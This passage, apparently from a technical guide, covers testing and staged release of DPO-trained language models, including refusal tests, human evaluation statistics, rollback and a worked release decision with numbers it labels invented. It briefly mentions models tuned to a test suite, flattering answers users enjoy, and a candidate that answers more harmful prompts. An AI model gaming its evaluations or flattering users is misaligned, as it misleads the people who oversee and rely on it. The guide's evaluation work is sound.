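The test suite should cover at least refusals, factual accuracy and reasoning. Refusal tests need both harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound risky, because a model can improve on one kind while getting worse on the other. Factual tests should count wrong answers separately from "I don't know" responses. Other tests depend on the product. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for example, NVIDIA measured the rate of calls to unavailable tools, which a small DPO run reduced from 1.25% to zero in one setting.

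Even if nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Repeating the failed tests on new prompts removes most false alarms. No suite can catch a failure that nobody thought to test for, and repeated use can slowly tune a model to the suite.

Human evaluators notice some differences that the benchmark suite misses. Online DPO brought the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 reasoning model no significant gain on public benchmarks, but the developers released the online DPO version because it did better in their human evaluations. Olmo 3's developers similarly preferred a DPO model that gave shorter answers, despite its lower mathematics scores. That model also performed better after reinforcement learning.

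Small human evaluations are often inconclusive. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) collected 448 judgments on 148 prompts and could not establish that DPO improved on SFT alone. If people have a clear preference on half the prompts, the standard error of one model's lead is 5.8 percentage points with 148 prompts. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,250 prompts. Human judges can also miss factual errors and rare dangerous answers.

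### Staged release and rollback

A staged release sends a small share of real traffic to the new model while the rest stays on the old one. It catches failures on prompts unlike those in earlier tests. Suppose each model handles 10,000 conversations, and serious failures occur in 0.1% of the old model's conversations and 0.3% of the new model's. The expected counts are 10 and 30, a difference that chance would rarely produce. A staged release would miss harm that develops over months and flattering answers that users enjoy.

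To be able to roll back, developers need to keep the old weights, tokenizer, system prompt and sampling settings together and ready to run. Restoring the old model does not remove the new one's responses from the data for the next round of training. Developers should label each stored response with the model version that generated it, so they can exclude a bad version's output.

### Hosted DPO services

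Some developers send their preference pairs to a hosted service that trains the model. The service may let them set only β, the number of epochs and a learning-rate multiplier, and may report only loss and accuracy on the pairs. Before choosing β, developers need to know whether the loss sums or averages log-probabilities. They also need to know which model is the reference when one job continues from another. If the service saves no intermediate checkpoints, developers can run separate jobs with one, two and three epochs as a rough substitute.

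Length alarms, regression tests and human comparisons need only the model's responses, so they work as usual. KL divergence is harder to measure. If the service can compute the probability of supplied text under both models, the customer can use the standard estimate. If it returns only next-token probabilities for new responses, the divergence between the two models' first-token distributions gives a lower bound on the divergence over full responses.

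Any yes-or-no property of the responses also gives a lower limit on the KL divergence. For example, if the share of answers over 400 tokens rises from 20% to 60%, the divergence is at least 0.38 nats. The true value could be a hundred times larger, so a small lower limit does not show that drift is small.

A customer can roll back only while the provider keeps the old model available. The customer should keep the old model running until the new one is known to work well, and should store the preference pairs and test results outside the provider's platform in case the provider retires the base model.

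### A release decision with invented numbers

A team trains a new candidate and also tests an earlier checkpoint from the same run.

| Measure | Current release | Candidate | Earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against a fixed baseline, 2,000 prompts | 52.0% | 56.0% | 54.6% |
| Mean length in tokens | 310 | 420 | 345 |
| KL from the original SFT model (nats) | 14 | 22 | 17 |
| Refusals, 500 harmful prompts | 96.0% | 91.0% | 95.4% |
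| Refusals, 500 harmless prompts that sound risky | 14.0% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

The candidate's higher win rate may partly reflect the judge's preference for long answers. When people compare the candidate with the current release on 400 prompts, they prefer the candidate on 190 and the current release on 175. The lead of 3.8 points has a standard error of 4.8, so the comparison does not confirm that the candidate is better.

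The refusal rate across both sets of prompts fell from 55.0% to 48.5%, partly because the candidate answers more harmless questions and partly because it answers more harmful ones. It answers 32 harmful prompts that the current release refused, and refuses only 7 that the current release answered. An imbalance this large would almost never occur by chance, so the team rejects the candidate regardless of its win rate.

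Most of the 32 answers are on topics where both responses in the training pairs were refusals. Training on such pairs also lowered refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiments. The team removes those pairs from the next batch and adds the 32 prompts to the regression suite.

The earlier checkpoint looks better, but 500 harmful prompts are too few to rule out a fall in refusal rate of more than two points, the team's preset limit. On 2,000 new harmful prompts, the earlier checkpoint answers 30 that the current release refused and refuses 22 that the current release answered. Its refusal rate is therefore 0.4 points lower, and the 95% interval extends to a fall of 1.1 points, which is within the limit. The team reads all 30 answers and finds none dangerous enough to block the release. On 1,000 further prompts, people prefer the earlier checkpoint by 7 points, with a standard error of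 3. The team releases it to 1% of traffic and keeps the current release ready in case they need to switch back.
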